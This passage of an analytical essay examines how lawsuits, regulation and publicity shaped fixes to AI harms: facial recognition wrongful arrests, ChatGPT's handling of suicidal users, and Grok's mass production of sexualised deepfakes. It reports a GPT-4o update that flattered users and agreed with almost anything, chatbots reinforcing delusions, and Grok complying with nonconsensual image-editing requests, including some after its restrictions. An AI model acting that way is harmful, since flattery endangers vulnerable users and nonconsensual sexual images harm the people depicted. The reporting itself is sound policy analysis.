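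Detroit's rules are stricter. They came from a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whose 2020 arrest was the first of these cases to become public. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that Detroit police now need independent evidence before they can use a match to seek an arrest warrant. Only 15 states had any law on police face recognition at the start of 2025. San Francisco and Boston have banned their police from using face recognition, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches.

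Private users face fewer rules. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system wrongly matched him to a man the casino had banned. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false, while a former guard put the figure close to 50%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition mainly in non-white neighbourhoods and confronted many innocent customers. The FTC then banned it from using the technology in stores for five years, which stopped its false alerts, but other shops kept similar systems.

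### Britain's choice of threshold

British police had a simple way to reduce bias in their searches of custody photos but abandoned it. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, tested the search program. At the setting then in use, it gave false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people, according to *The Guardian*. Police leaders raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the change after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

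In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on how forces use these searches. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* acknowledges some steps to deal with bias but finds that more is needed to prevent wrongful arrests. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says police still use the program at settings that are more likely to misidentify women and Asian and Black people.

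UK police now run more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, up from about 250,000 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. A match doesn't count as legal evidence of identity, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Forces also couldn't clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. A better program would help, and the government has bought one, but the police could have reduced the harm in 2024 by accepting fewer leads.

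### Chatbots and people in distress

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that giving more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. Some testers had sensed that something was wrong before the release, but the company had no test for flattery, and users in a trial had liked the new version.

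This supports Suleyman's argument that deployment reveals faults quickly. It also shows that learning from users can cause a fault, since people may rate agreement highly even when it is bad for them. An agreeable chatbot can be dangerous for someone with a delusion or thoughts of suicide.

The table sets the main events in order. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and was especially popular with teenagers.

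| Date | Outside pressure | Company action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI adds some safeguards for minors |
| August 2025 | Parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sue OpenAI | OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven companies | OpenAI adds parental controls |
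| October 2025 | California passes a companion-chatbot law, and two US senators propose banning such chatbots for minors | OpenAI retrains GPT-5, and Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for minors |
| November 2025 | Families and users file seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Character.AI and Google, its licensee and co-defendant, agree to settle with several families |

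OpenAI published its most useful figures on 27 October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT did not necessarily make these people worse off, and some may have had nobody else to talk to.

The company had retrained GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, so that it would recognise distress, avoid encouraging self-harm and direct people to human help. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged 9% of the new version's replies unacceptable, down about 61% from 23% for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard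 for a good reply was uncertain.

Most of this gain probably came from safety training, because both versions were GPT-5 and only about two months apart. The effect of the earlier move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is less clear. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested both models with 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had bypassed the ChatGPT app, which has extra safeguards, and had tested GPT-5 before the October update.

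OpenAI also estimated that unacceptable replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use. If that improvement lasted and the number of such conversations grew by half, in line with ChatGPT's growth to 1.2 billion weekly users, there would still be about 48% fewer bad replies in total (1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525). This is one of the better examples of an improvement large enough to outweigh growth in use, though OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the test and supplied the figures.

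The timing doesn't show whether lawsuits caused the improvement. In early August 2025, three weeks before the parents sued, OpenAI announced that it was working with doctors on how to respond to users in distress. But by then journalists had reported many cases of chatbots reinforcing users' delusions, and Character.AI was already in court. The parents' suit may have made OpenAI move faster or publish more. No company offers a good comparison, because by September the FTC had questioned every large American provider of companion chatbots.

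Some pressure also worked against safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. It didn't remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Limits on minors and California's law

Character.AI's case is clearer, because a more capable model had little to do with it. In October 2025 the company said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would limit them to two hours a day until then. California's law didn't require this. The announcement came a year after the first lawsuit and one day after the senators proposed their ban, so legal and political risk is the most likely reason.

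Enforcing the ban required technology to estimate users' ages, and those estimates are sometimes wrong. Teenagers could also lie about their age or move to another chatbot. If they moved to one with weaker safeguards, the ban may have done more to reduce Character.AI's legal risk than to protect them.

California's law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots, saying it might amount to a total ban.

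It is too early to judge the law by its results. Operators don't have to report to the state until July 2027, when they must disclose how often they referred users to crisis services. A higher number could mean that more users were in danger or that chatbots detected more of those who were.

Suicide deaths are also a difficult measure of a chatbot's effects. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or about 14,000 a week. More than a billion people use the chatbot, so some of those who die will have used it, whether or not it affected them. A better study would follow similar people using chatbots with different safeguards and compare their rates of self-harm and hospital visits. OpenAI's figures measure what the chatbot wrote, so they can't show how many people it helped or hurt.

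### How Grok spread sexual deepfakes

Better technology made this harm more widespread. The first deepfakes, in 2017, required a powerful computer, some skill and many pictures of the victim. Later programs needed only one photo, but people still had to find and use a special app. By the end of 2025, anyone on the social network X could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit it to show her in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly, where she and her colleagues could see it.

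xAI had warning of the danger. In August 2025 it had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting, and journalists at The Verge quickly got it to show Taylor Swift topless without asking for nudity. X then added a button for editing other people's pictures in late December, and events moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India gives X 72 hours to act, and French ministers report the images to prosecutors |
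| 5 January | Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, says it has made urgent contact with X |
| 9 January | X restricts Grok's image replies to paying customers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
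| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images. *The New York Times* estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two counts used different definitions and covered slightly different dates. The Center couldn't see the original photos or the requests, so its total may include pictures that were already revealing or that people made of themselves.

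The newspaper counted about 4.4 million images of all kinds posted by Grok in the nine days it studied, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days. This roughly 14-fold rise came after Elon Musk, who owns xAI, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's abilities can hardly have changed that much in a week. Greater capability was needed to produce the images, but they became common because of publicity and an easy-to-use button.

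X's first restriction left the feature available to anyone who paid. The stronger one came after two countries had imposed blocks and Ofcom had begun investigating. This timing strongly suggests that pressure caused the change, since the company could have disabled the feature any time after the complaints began.

The stronger restriction was incomplete. Nine Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person hadn't consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 late in the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests, so refusal was technically feasible. Google's and OpenAI's safeguards had gaps too. WIRED had reported in December that people were using their models to turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures.

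### The Take It Down Act

The United States already had a law against some of these images. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025 and immediately made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces these platform requirements.

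The Act's criminal provisions had been in force for seven months when the Grok scandal began, so they evidently didn't deter people on X. One reason may be that the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most bikini pictures. Another is that prosecutors can pursue only a tiny share of offenders. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in 2026 in what officials described as the first conviction under the Act.

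The removal duty came too late to affect the scandal, and a 48-hour limit is poorly suited to images made this quickly. At the rate the Center estimated, Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute, or roughly 545,000 in 48 hours. Removal can still help a victim a great deal if one image is circulating at her school, but she has to find and report it first. X's restriction at least stopped some images before anyone saw them.

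Early results of the removal duty are hard to measure because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they get or how fast they respond. Even those numbers wouldn't cover images in private chats. Victims may soon also be able to sue people who make sexual deepfakes of them. The Senate passed Dick Durbin's bill to allow this in January 2026, but it still needed House approval.

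### Capability, pressure and the cost of a fix

Face recognition errors at borders and on phones could not have fallen without more capable systems, since no police rule could have made a program distinguish faces that it confused. Capability may also matter for chatbots, because a model has to process a long conversation accurately to detect that someone's mood is getting worse. Sexual deepfakes were only possible with capable models, but rival products show that xAI didn't need a better model to refuse requests for them.

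Pressure had the clearest effect on companies that already had the means to improve. Microsoft could balance its data, X could switch off a feature, and Character.AI could exclude minors. In the Lipps case, West Fargo's officers avoided a wrongful arrest simply by treating the match as a lead.

How much the owner of a system loses by fixing it also seems to matter. Correcting the gender programs made them more attractive to customers, so the companies had little reason to resist once the audit had embarrassed them. British police lost three quarters of their possible matches under the higher threshold, and they abandoned it. OpenAI quickly withdrew an update that users mocked, but restored an older model that many users loved. Publicity may therefore be enough when safety improves a product, but a rule with penalties is probably necessary when safety makes the product less useful to the people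 who own or buy it.

OpenAI's models now give better replies to suicidal users, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater capability and how much from outside pressure. A stronger model, new safety training, lawsuits and bad press all came within a few months. Testing GPT-4o after giving it the same training as GPT-5 would answer part of the question. If it did as well as GPT-5, the newer model's extra capability wasn't needed, and OpenAI could have protected users sooner. Only OpenAI can run that experiment, because it has never released GPT-4o's weights.
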